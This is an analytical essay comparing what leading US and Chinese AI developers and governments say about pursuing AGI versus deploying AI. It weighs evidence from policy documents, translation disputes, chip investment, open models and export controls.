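# What leading AI developers in the United States and China say they prioritise, and what they do

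## What is being compared, and how priorities can be observed

Artificial intelligence companies in the United States and China build much the same kind of large models, which learn from text, images and computer code, and then answer questions, write software or operate other programs. But observers often say the two groups have opposite aims. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics described the usual view, which he went on to qualify, that American laboratories race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) with closed models, while Chinese ones follow fast and concentrate on spreading open models.

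Governments and companies act on beliefs about this contrast. The analyst Kyle Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, describes the fear that China might reach AGI first as a key rationale for American export controls on advanced chips. American companies have used the same fear in lobbying. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), OpenAI has opposed certain copyright rules, arguing that they would damage American prospects in the race. Such arguments are much weaker if Chinese developers are not trying to reach AGI first.

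### The developers

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release in late 2022 set off the current AI boom. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models and makes its money from advertising. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing. It had invested about $14 billion in OpenAI by early 2025, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

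In China, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which was still its only backer in early 2025; by July 2026 DeepSeek was closing a funding round, as The Straits Times' *China's mysterious new billionaires are conquering the world* (2026) reported. Alibaba runs shopping sites and a large cloud business, and develops the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, does its AI research in a unit called Seed. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat. Moonshot is a start-up whose Kimi models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2019. MiniMax, another start-up, works on models that combine text with other media and is listed in Hong Kong. Baidu, the search company, demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared.

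### Governments and companies

In discussions of AI, "China" can mean the Chinese government or many competing companies, and "the United States" is just as ambiguous. The comparison therefore involves four actors, and much of the disagreement comes from substituting one for another.

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, The Wire China, 2025), for example, compares China's government with America's companies. Its evidence about China is mostly party resolutions, government plans for computing power and data, and the absence of any state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Its evidence about America is largely what chief executives write and what their companies invest. A reader could therefore come away thinking that Chinese firms have no interest in AGI. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said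 in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", and Chan gives similar remarks from the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a founder's ambition as a state programme.

In the United States too, the government's priorities differ from the companies'. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. But the government later allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a sign that it has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Chorzempa found the two governments' AI plans strikingly similar, since both aim to speed up development and adoption at the same time.

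The separation is never complete, because Chinese officials license chatbots and reward companies that take up official slogans, and American companies are close to the people who write policy. Johanna Costigan, also in the DigiChina forum, suggested that people in America discuss AGI mostly in reaction to statements from the laboratories, while in China officials give companies cues that favour today's AI.

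### What AGI, frontier research and deployment mean

AGI, broadly, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares companies' definitions and finds that they set different thresholds. OpenAI's charter requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind requires AI to be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft describes a point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks. A system that can do only desk work could therefore meet Google DeepMind's definition but not Microsoft's, which includes physical tasks such as mending a pipe. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI", which would apply once an AI could get hired, without being recognised as an AI, for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's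 chief executive, has spoken of AI performing more than 80% of human capabilities.

Definitions of AGI can also be financial. Leaked documents from the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, a threshold that would affect who could use which technology, and for how long. Fletcher and Khan regard company definitions as political instruments for reasons like this. Two executives who say they are pursuing AGI may therefore mean different things, even if they work at the same company. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* notes that Chinese firms often have no shared definition, so a public remark may represent only the speaker's view.

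Wanting AGI is also different from expecting it soon. A company can have AGI as a distant goal for decades without racing anyone, since a race makes sense mainly to people who think AGI is a few years away.

Frontier research is work meant to produce models more capable than any that exist, including experiments as well as large training runs. A laboratory that reproduces a rival's best model is catching up rather than doing frontier research, even if its methods and costs look the same. Frontier research also doesn't prove an interest in AGI, since a company may want the best model because customers will pay for it.

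Sectoral deployment, or diffusion, means using existing AI across industries, public services and consumer products. The Chinese government's programme for this is AI Plus, which the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* set out in August 2025.

### One Chinese phrase, two English ones

The phrase 通用人工智能 combines 通用 ("general" or "all-purpose") with the ordinary Chinese term for AI. Chinese scientists use it for AGI, and *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) prints the English term and its abbreviation beside it. The phrase can equally mean general-purpose AI, as opposed to a system that only recognises faces or only plays Go.

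In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* gives three possible translations of the term in a footnote. Later that year an article in People's Daily, the party newspaper, explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate on the subject takes this as proof that the leadership meant something mundane, but the passage, which Chan quotes, could support either a mundane or a more ambitious translation. It equates the term with "strong AI" and describes a machine that solves unfamiliar problems creatively, as a person would. Its example, however, is a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it knows to a new task, which is roughly what a good chatbot does.

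The choice between "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI" changes how a news report reads. The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (June 2023) reported that People's Daily had vowed to unleash the potential of "artificial general intelligence". The uses listed were office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting. If the same sentence said "general-purpose AI" instead, it would describe ordinary industrial policy.

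Something similar happened in March 2026 with China's 15th Five-Year Plan, in which the phrase takes up half a sentence. Euclera's English version reads "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A post about the same words on the forum LessWrong was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. A reader pointed out the other translation, and the poster agreed that it "certainly changes things", though another commenter added that five-year plans commit state resources in a way that earlier AI documents did not. Specialists also differed. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) presented the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, whereas the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* stressed adoption across the economy.

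Translators can also understate ambitions. The English version of Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, uses "general purpose AI" throughout its title and summary, although Zhu runs a Beijing institute whose goal is AGI in the strong sense.

The best way to resolve the ambiguity is probably to look at what officials use the phrase for. When China's industry ministry listed "AGI" as a funding area, the projects involved data centres with 1,024 chips, and the ministry grouped them with the metaverse. ChinaTalk's sceptic calls this a rounding error next to American clusters, which seems right. Company founders are clearer about what they mean. Liang used the English letters, and Wu said he meant human-level general abilities, with self-improving superintelligence to follow. The ambiguity therefore mostly affects what one can conclude about the state.

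### Rivals for the same chips, and useful to each other

A developer has to rank its aims when it is short of chips, engineers or money. A chip being used to answer a customer's question cannot run an experiment at the same time, an engineer who is adapting a model for hospitals is not designing its successor, and money spent subsidising a shopping assistant cannot fund a training run.

But deployment can also help research. Customers bring in revenue, and their use exposes failures that laboratory tests would miss. Better models in turn make new applications possible. The Five-Year Plan evidently reflects this view, since it makes "high-value application scenarios" a driver of model upgrading straight after its half sentence about general AI. Having many applications therefore does not show that a developer has given up on AGI, and a developer that talks constantly about AGI may still need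 customers.

### What to look at instead of words

A stated priority is what a developer says it aims at, in charters, filings, speeches or testimony. An observed priority is what it puts first when it cannot do everything, as shown by its spending, staffing, products and refusals. The two can differ because it is easy to state a priority without acting on it. Song-Chun Zhu told an interviewer in March 2026 that most people at companies who speak of AGI use it "as a term for fundraising", though he is hardly neutral, since he presents his own virtual child, Tong Tong, as the first AGI agent. ByteDance and Z.ai sent flowers to the opening of an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, according to Qian in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*. Americans can also gain from what they say about AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation that many who promote the story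 of a race with China stand to benefit from it through investment or looser regulation.

A costly signal is an act that supports a stated aim and that someone without that aim would have strong reason to avoid. Chan proposes three for the Chinese government: importing as many Nvidia H200 chips as possible, taking over companies' data centres to pool computing power, and steering developers away from open models. As of February 2026 he saw none of them. Their absence is decent evidence against an all-out state sprint, but weaker evidence against a slower effort, because a government that holds back imports to build up its own chip industry might want that industry's chips for AGI later. The signals can also change. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that laboratory leaders at a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2026 reported no government pressure to close their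 models, while, according to press reports, Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

A company's choices reveal most about its priorities when it could have chosen otherwise, and it is hard to tell whether Chinese companies could. In early 2025 none of them was building clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies were. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate blames export controls. The sceptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, in small and scattered clusters, so Chinese companies lacked conviction. But many owners held those chips, so the national total does not show that DeepSeek or Moonshot could have assembled 100,000 of them and chose not to.

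With that caution, six measures are worth following:

- Capital expenditure, the money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, shows the size of a bet. In early 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade, which suggests a real change of mind. Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024 alone. Neither figure separates chips for research from chips that the company rents to cloud customers, and absolute sums reflect wealth as much as will.
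- The division of computing power between research and inference (running a trained model to answer users) comes closest to measuring priority directly. Companies seldom publish it. The categories also leak, since a laboratory may run a finished model at length just to produce training material for the next one.
- Staffing shows whom a company wants and whom it lets decide. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to head research at ByteDance Seed in February 2025, as CNBC (2026) reported, and Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist. An article from the Chinese outlet LatePost, which appears in English in Zhou (2026), in *The Thirty-Something Coup*, describes technologists of about thirty who gained power before their products had proved themselves commercially. In Chinese internet companies, that power used to follow revenue. Still, a better shopping assistant needs good researchers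 too.
- Product launches say little by themselves, because nearly every developer sells something. Turning down a profitable product is stronger evidence, provided the company had the people and chips to build it. Timing can mislead: Baidu had to wait months for a licence before it could open Ernie to the general public.
- Financing terms show who is prepared to wait, and for what. Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns, a demand that High-Flyer's money spared DeepSeek. Most contracts are private, though, and a founder who accepts impatient money may have had no other offer.
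- Pricing shows how hard a company is trying to win users. The profile *Yang Zhilin* (2026) credits Moonshot's Kimi K3 with leading capabilities "at a third of the cost". A low price may come from an efficient model, from a subsidy or from indifference to revenue, and without the company's costs nobody outside can tell which.

None of this covers military work. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China has a top-down AGI effort, but he has acknowledged that he could not see into its defence sector. The commentary on *Reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a translated Chinese army newspaper article, notes this limitation.

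### Three views

There are three main views of the evidence. The first is that American firms race to AGI while China deploys. In High Capacity's *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. The second is that China pursues both AGI and deployment. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces the AGI strand in official documents back to 2017. The third is that developers in the two countries want much the same things but differ in what they can afford. Its supporters can point to an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies, in iFeng's *中国AI为什么追得这么快？* (2026), that Chinese technology companies invested less than a fifth as much as their American peers. The three views differ partly on whether the conduct of officials or of founders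 counts as China's, and partly on whether applications are the goal in China or a way to fund something else. The hardest question is what a Chinese laboratory would do if it had as many chips and as much money as an American one.

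## The view that American firms race to AGI while China deploys AI

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has worked out this view in the most detail. He presented it on April 16, 2026 to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, at a hearing on Chinese theft of American AI technology. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), he granted that American models were ahead by several months or more and that American companies had far more computing power. He said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI. But he thinks Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a tool for improving factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. In his account, Chinese industry as a whole is running several other races: to make models efficient, to get people to adopt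 them, and to build them into physical machines. China is also trying to make its own chips.

Chan sums up his view by calling the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they take AI very seriously without organising their plans around AGI. He used the phrase in *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast conversation with David Edelman of MIT and Ryan Hass of Brookings.

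CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* lists several others who hold similar views. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu argue that AGI distracts American companies while China works on near-term applications. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at Lawfare, want the United States to become more like China in this respect. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line". These writers mostly want to change American policy, and a sharp contrast with China helps their case, which is a reason to check how sharp the contrast is.

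### Why Beijing might not want to race

In his February 2026 newsletter, Chan gave several reasons why Chinese officials might care less about AGI than American ones do. One is doubt that today's methods will produce AGI soon. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The closest Chinese statement Chan found came from a senior DeepSeek researcher, who spoke of AI taking over human work in 10 to 20 years.

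Coming second also seems less frightening in China. At the AGI-Next Frontier Summit at Tsinghua University, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that "once a technical path is validated, Chinese teams can rapidly replicate" it. If Yao is right, China can let American companies pay to find the path. But Yao works for a company, and his remark is not evidence that officials agree. Someone could also hold his view and still want AGI, as long as they didn't mind getting it a little later.

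Chan's broader explanation is that Beijing sees AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. The AI Plus programme resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to spread the internet through the economy. He writes that "nobody 'won' the internet" and that the countries that gained from it were those that used it well.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reached much the same conclusion in their September 2025 essay for The Wire China. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one. They treat the leadership's 2024 resolution on reform as its main statement of economic aims, which are to move away from growth based on cheap exports and to end dependence on foreign technology. AI adoption directly serves the first aim.

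Perhaps their best evidence is the order of events. In 2024, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 came close to the best Western models. Beijing responded by pushing adoption harder through AI Plus, whereas a government in a race to AGI might have paid for a much larger model. Officials may have left frontier research alone because the companies were already doing well at it. Still, the response fits what the leadership was telling its own members. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the message at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 was to "maintain an application-oriented approach".

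### Efficiency

Much of the efficiency work concerns attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of a text to the others. Standard attention compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the computation this step requires. DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces the computation by selecting the earlier tokens that are likely to matter and making the full comparison only with those. Z.ai has adopted the method. Moonshot combines standard attention with "linear" attention, for which computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The combined design can handle up to a million tokens. Chinese developers also rely heavily on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

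Another method, called quantisation, is to store the model's parameters less precisely. Developers commonly use 16 bits of memory for each parameter, which is a number. Using four bits limits each parameter to 16 values, but shrinks a model with a trillion parameters from about two terabytes to half a terabyte. Alibaba has pushed quantisation with its Qwen models. Such coarse rounding can make a model worse, as Chan told the committee. Moonshot built the rounding into the training of Kimi K2 Thinking, which can help a model adapt to it.

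In the Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan says DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power, though training on the outputs of American models may explain some of this.

American companies also work on efficiency, including four-bit formats. Chan calls efficiency a priority in China because it is much more central to Chinese laboratories' research, but he concedes that this is "largely out of necessity". A laboratory intent on AGI but short of chips would do the same research, so we can infer a lot about Chinese developers' circumstances from this work, but very little about their aims.

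### Adoption

Most leading American models are closed, and customers pay to use them through a subscription or a programming interface. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish at least their models' trained parameters. In his Brookings article, Chan writes that the plan is to give the model away, let other people build software around it, and then charge for integration and support. A developer can also keep selling access to the model. Chan told Scientific American that Moonshot could keep earning money from subscriptions and its own programming interface after other companies had begun hosting Kimi K3.

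The approach has won users abroad, including in America. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Edelman said in the conversation with Chan and colleagues that American companies tell him privately that they feel uncomfortable running Chinese models but do so because of the price.

Open release means giving up revenue, which suggests that it is a real priority. Chan acknowledges that American companies have earned far more from direct use of their models. But a developer with a second-best model gives up less, since fewer customers would pay full price for it. Chan (2026) also says, in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, that openness let Chinese models catch up in global reach while they still lagged in quality. Publishing the weights may therefore be the best move for a developer that is behind, whatever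 its ultimate goal. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models, and its founder is among the Chinese executives most openly committed to AGI.

### Physical machines

ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a smartphone on which the Doubao assistant can operate apps as a person would, for example to order food or book concert tickets. Such phones soon had trouble accessing major apps such as WeChat. Huawei has instead worked with app developers so that the phone's agent can interact with the agents inside their apps. Alibaba is connecting its many consumer services through its Qwen app.

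Carmakers such as Nio, XPeng and BYD have put voice assistants and driving software in their cars. Nio and Xiaomi are testing humanoid robots on assembly lines, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators generate training data for robots. Robotics has a prominent place in the latest Five-Year Plan and is a key target of a $138 billion state venture capital fund.

Chan expects China to innovate faster than the United States in robotics because it already makes the sensors, batteries and motors that robots need, and has the factories to use them. Robots in factories produce data, engineers use the data to build better robots, and factories buy more of them.

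The Chinese state's funding of humanoid robots is the best evidence for a distinct Chinese priority. A shortage of advanced chips doesn't explain that funding, though it may explain why a laboratory works on sparse attention. But Chan told the committee that Waymo and Tesla lead the world in autonomous driving technology, and that American companies are pioneers in the models that control robots. He expects China's advantage to be in producing the machines at scale. Also, most of the companies that make cars and robots don't train the leading language models, so a humanoid on Nio's assembly line would not be evidence of whether DeepSeek wants AGI. ByteDance and Alibaba are more informative, since both train large models and put them into consumer products.

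### Chips of its own

Chan does think China has something like a Manhattan Project, but for semiconductors. In 2014 the Chinese government set out to lead the world in all major parts of the industry by 2030. American restrictions then made this goal urgent. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured its chips. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. By 2025 Chinese chips had about 41% of China's AI chip market, where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023.

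Chan recounts in the Brookings article that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. Because Beijing could have allowed more imports, this is fairly strong evidence that the government ranks self-sufficiency above giving Chinese laboratories more good chips immediately. The decision is not evidence of the laboratories' own priorities, because they didn't make it.

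### The exceptions are most of the leading laboratories

In his testimony, Chan named DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese companies that also talk about achieving AGI. In his newsletter two months earlier, he also listed the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and wrote that such talk was frequent. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said the company's original goal was to explore what AGI ultimately is. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said the company's name refers to a "moonshot" to reach AGI. These five companies are a large share of China's top model developers, so it is odd to treat them as exceptions.

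This is compatible with Chan's claim, which concerns policymakers and the AI industry "as a whole", including carmakers, robot makers and cloud providers. But by that broad definition, the American industry is also busy deploying AI. In the same testimony, Chan credited American start-ups and established businesses with driving the adoption of AI across the economy. Much of the contrast comes from comparing a few American laboratories with the whole of Chinese industry. Edelman made a similar comparison on the podcast when he said that American labs were "chasing the prize" while the Chinese government, in partnership with the labs there, was chasing the application.

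In June Chan spoke more directly about the founders, saying that for the most part AGI is "not really their overriding goal". This may be true, but their products don't prove it, because a company that wants AGI still has to earn money. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that American firms focus too narrowly on AGI but denies that China has played it down.

### The American half

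The label is a fair description of the leading American laboratories. Edelman notes that some of them name AGI, or its safe development, as their purpose in their founding documents. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman predict AGI within a few years.

This view fits the American government less well, and the fit has changed with the administration. According to The Wire China, the Biden administration reportedly introduced its chip controls and its "diffusion rule", which limited other countries' access to American technology, partly out of a wish to reach AGI before China. As of September 2025, the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI and more interested in having the world use American chips, models and software.

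The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has much in common with Chinese policy. It supports open models on the grounds that, without strong American ones, Chinese models will take over an important route to users around the world. Chan agrees with this reasoning. The White House also treated slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck, and recommended regulatory sandboxes where companies could try out AI tools. Since then the government has introduced standards for AI agents, which should make the agents easier to deploy.

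American officials nevertheless often talk about a race. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Hass pointed out that the administration uses this language to justify more energy production and less regulation, and Edelman thought it was more a rationalisation of American policy than the motive for it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the race narrative to technology companies and investors, who have promoted it in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. That article draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for the Wire China essay.

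### What would count against the view

Chan's three signals of a state sprint, which concern chip imports, data centres and open models, can also be used to test the view. Chan said in February that people should take notice of a sudden change on these points.

Data centre policy has changed little. The Five-Year Plan gives central planners more say over where new data centres go, which the DigiChina forum explains mainly as a way to stop local officials from wasting money. The plan also encourages organisations to use public clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. Neither measure amounts to seizing the companies' chips for a national AGI project. The same analysis puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States, which counts against the view that China is already ahead in spreading AI.

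The official position on open models has shifted more. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought official support for them was unlikely to weaken soon, and Asia Society reported that Xi Jinping praised open source again at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. But in the same month Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, for instance by systems that can write malicious software on their own.

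Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported the thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, more than two trillion parameters, or capabilities among the global top ten. The thresholds come from a post by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. According to the post, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. The account had an obvious interest in reassuring foreign customers, and neither company immediately confirmed the report. If the post is accurate, Beijing can now block open releases of the best Chinese models but has begun by approving them. That is a partial move on Chan's indicator, but the ministry's stated concern about cyberattacks explains it at least as well as a race to AGI would.

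All of these indicators concern the government, and Chan offers none for the companies. A good indicator would be how a company uses additional chips. A company mainly interested in deployment should use most of them to serve customers. If a company took chips away from its popular products to train a larger model, that would be evidence against the view. Chan's remarks in July offer evidence both for and against it. He noted that new models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba were reaching several trillion parameters, a size that many people outside China had thought impossible on Chinese hardware. At least some Chinese developers have evidently been using scarce chips to get closer to the frontier. But Moonshot then gave away the weights of Kimi K3, as a company trying to win the adoption race would.

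## The view that China pursues AGI and deployment together

Johnson (2025) makes the fullest argument against calling China's strategy "application-first", in an October study for the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington. Johnson argues that Beijing is pursuing AGI and deployment together rather than choosing between them. Breakthroughs at the frontier would give China a general intelligence of its own, free of foreign control, while deployment across the economy brings growth, profits and political legitimacy. If the two goals support each other, officials' push to put AI into factories and hospitals is not evidence that they don't want AGI.

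The "new national system", as party documents call it, links the pillars. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and competitions, and sets standards for testing and safety. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance then have to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. Jamestown calls AGI a "top-priority project" of the party's technology planners.

The policy documents offer much stronger evidence that the Chinese state wants frontier research as well as deployment than that AGI is the goal of the research.

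In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate between a Believer and a Sceptic over whether China is racing to AGI. ChinaTalk judged the Sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. A few of the debate's points are now out of date because it predates both the AI Plus document and the current Five-Year Plan.

### The 2017 plan and the 2018 study session

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 called for China to keep pace with the world's best in AI by 2020 and make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025. By 2030, China was to become the main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

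Jamestown finds AGI already in this plan, quoting a line about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", where "general artificial intelligence" translates 通用人工智能. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, had translated the same words as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". ("Data models" looks like a slip, as the Chinese has "mathematical models".) The phrase's position matters more than its translation. It is the last item in an entry on big data, after natural language understanding and decisions with incomplete information, and that entry is one of eight on basic theory. This would be a strange place for the State Council to mention a machine as capable as a person.

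Jamestown also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation means doing well on examples outside the training data. Almost every researcher wants that, including those building systems that only read X-rays. The plan has a bolder phrase, which Jamestown doesn't use, about learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But that phrase describes hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines work together.

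The circumstances also support the modest reading. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and industrial automation. ChinaTalk's Sceptic adds that the government spent only about $300 million on its "AI megaproject", which funded dozens of small research projects. The industry ministry's follow-up plan for 2018 to 2020 focused on bringing AI into manufacturing (DigiChina, *Translation*).

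Still, the 2017 plan promises long-term support for basic research and expects successful applications to improve the technology in turn, so it hardly puts applications first. Jamestown is right that both pillars were there from the beginning, but AGI was at most one research topic among dozens. The study also quotes the Chinese term for AGI from the 2017 plan, but later contradicts itself by saying that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term.

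In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI. He urged scientists to explore the "uncharted zones" of the field and seek disruptive breakthroughs in its theory, methods, tools and systems. He also called AI a strategic lever for winning the global competition in science and technology. Jamestown concedes that Xi didn't use the term AGI but argues that his speech presupposed the ambition to achieve it.

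Xi's speech is good evidence that he wanted China to lead in research, but it is no evidence about AGI. He was largely repeating the 2017 plan, which had already called for breakthroughs in "theory, methods, tools, and systems", and a leader could say the same about semiconductors or gene editing.

### The Politburo in 2023, and what the ministries made of it

In April 2023 the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能. Even ChinaTalk's Sceptic considers this a first for the top leadership. Jamestown's history omits the meeting, going straight from Xi's remarks in 2018 to those of April 2025. This is odd, because the 2023 statement supports its thesis better than either set of remarks.

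Both sides cite the timing of the announcement, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The Believer says everybody was talking about AGI, so the leaders must have discussed human-level intelligence. The Sceptic thinks they had large language models in mind. To settle the matter, the Sceptic looks at what happened next, since party media usually explain an important announcement and ministries then turn it into programmes.

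The People's Daily article that followed described general-purpose AI as still in its early stages, and the Sceptic concludes that nobody in the leadership was "feeling the AGI". That goes too far, because a technology at an early stage can still be a goal. The Believer points to a later article in the same newspaper, published in February 2025, by Gao Wen, who heads the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, and called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers. Gao is an adviser and does not set policy, but his article shows that strong AI was a respectable idea in the party's own newspaper.

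The Politburo's wording alone could support either side, but the industry ministry's funding round supports the Sceptic. The round called for a data centre with 1,024 chips, about one hundredth of what American companies were putting into a single cluster by early 2025, and it also covered humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Ministry officials evidently took the phrase to mean one promising new industry among several.

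### Beijing's institute and the local programmes

The clearest official commitment to AGI in the strong sense is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which Song-Chun Zhu runs. It opened in 2020 with support from the city government and the national ministries of science and education, and works with Peking and Tsinghua universities. According to Jamestown, its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a human being. That goal goes well beyond an ordinary office chatbot. The central government therefore supported AGI research before ChatGPT existed, though supporting one institute does not make AGI a national priority.

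In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures on 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence) as part of its plan to become a global AI centre. The city promised to pool computing power from several clouds, create open training datasets and pay for research on large models. It also wanted to explore "new paths" to AGI through embodied systems, which act in the physical world, and systems that imitate the brain. The measures also list uses in government, medicine, finance and autonomous driving. Jamestown emphasises the research and ChinaTalk's Sceptic the uses. The text supports both, and it fits the two-pillar view better than any other local document.

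The term means less in some other places. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a competition in "general artificial intelligence innovation application" that drew more than 120 companies. Days later Anhui province helped host a similar contest for over 300 project teams, with subsidies for winners who set up in the province. A province that wants to attract companies has reason to use the most fashionable name for AI, but these events were about applying it, so "general-purpose AI" is the better translation here.

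Shanghai's programme of April 2025 had more scientific content. It divided AGI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Large language models alone would not cover this list, which suggests that Shanghai's officials had a broad research agenda in mind and weren't planning to reach AGI quickly by training ever larger models, which is what the leading American laboratories hoped to do.

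### From the April 2025 session to AI Plus

Xi discussed AI again at a Politburo study session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. He wanted China to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and to develop basic theory, methods and tools, along with software and hardware that it controls. Jamestown interprets the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI.

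Jamestown reasons that Xi was including general intelligence because he used the phrase "new generation AI", which the 2017 plan had defined to include it. But this argument depends on the mention of 通用人工智能 under big data, which is too weak to support it. Jamestown also leaves out the best-known line from the session, the instruction to keep AI development application-oriented. Xi supported both pillars in April 2025, and if he ranked them at all, he put application first.

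In June 2025 the industry ministry met to discuss Xi's instructions and told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". Jamestown concludes that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". This is probably the least convincing step in its argument. By a general large model, the ministry meant one like Qwen or DeepSeek's V3, as opposed to a model that a steel company trains on its own data. China already had many such general models, none of which was AGI, when the ministry met.

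AI Plus began as a brief mention in the premier's 2024 work report. As late as July 2025, Singer and Sheehan described it as a "policy meme", a rallying cry without a plan or a division of duties. ChinaTalk's Sceptic recounts that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek met Premier Li Qiang while Li was preparing the 2025 work report. The finished report again included AI Plus, along with wide use of large models and "AI-enabled phones and computers", but it did not reflect any case Liang may have made for AGI.

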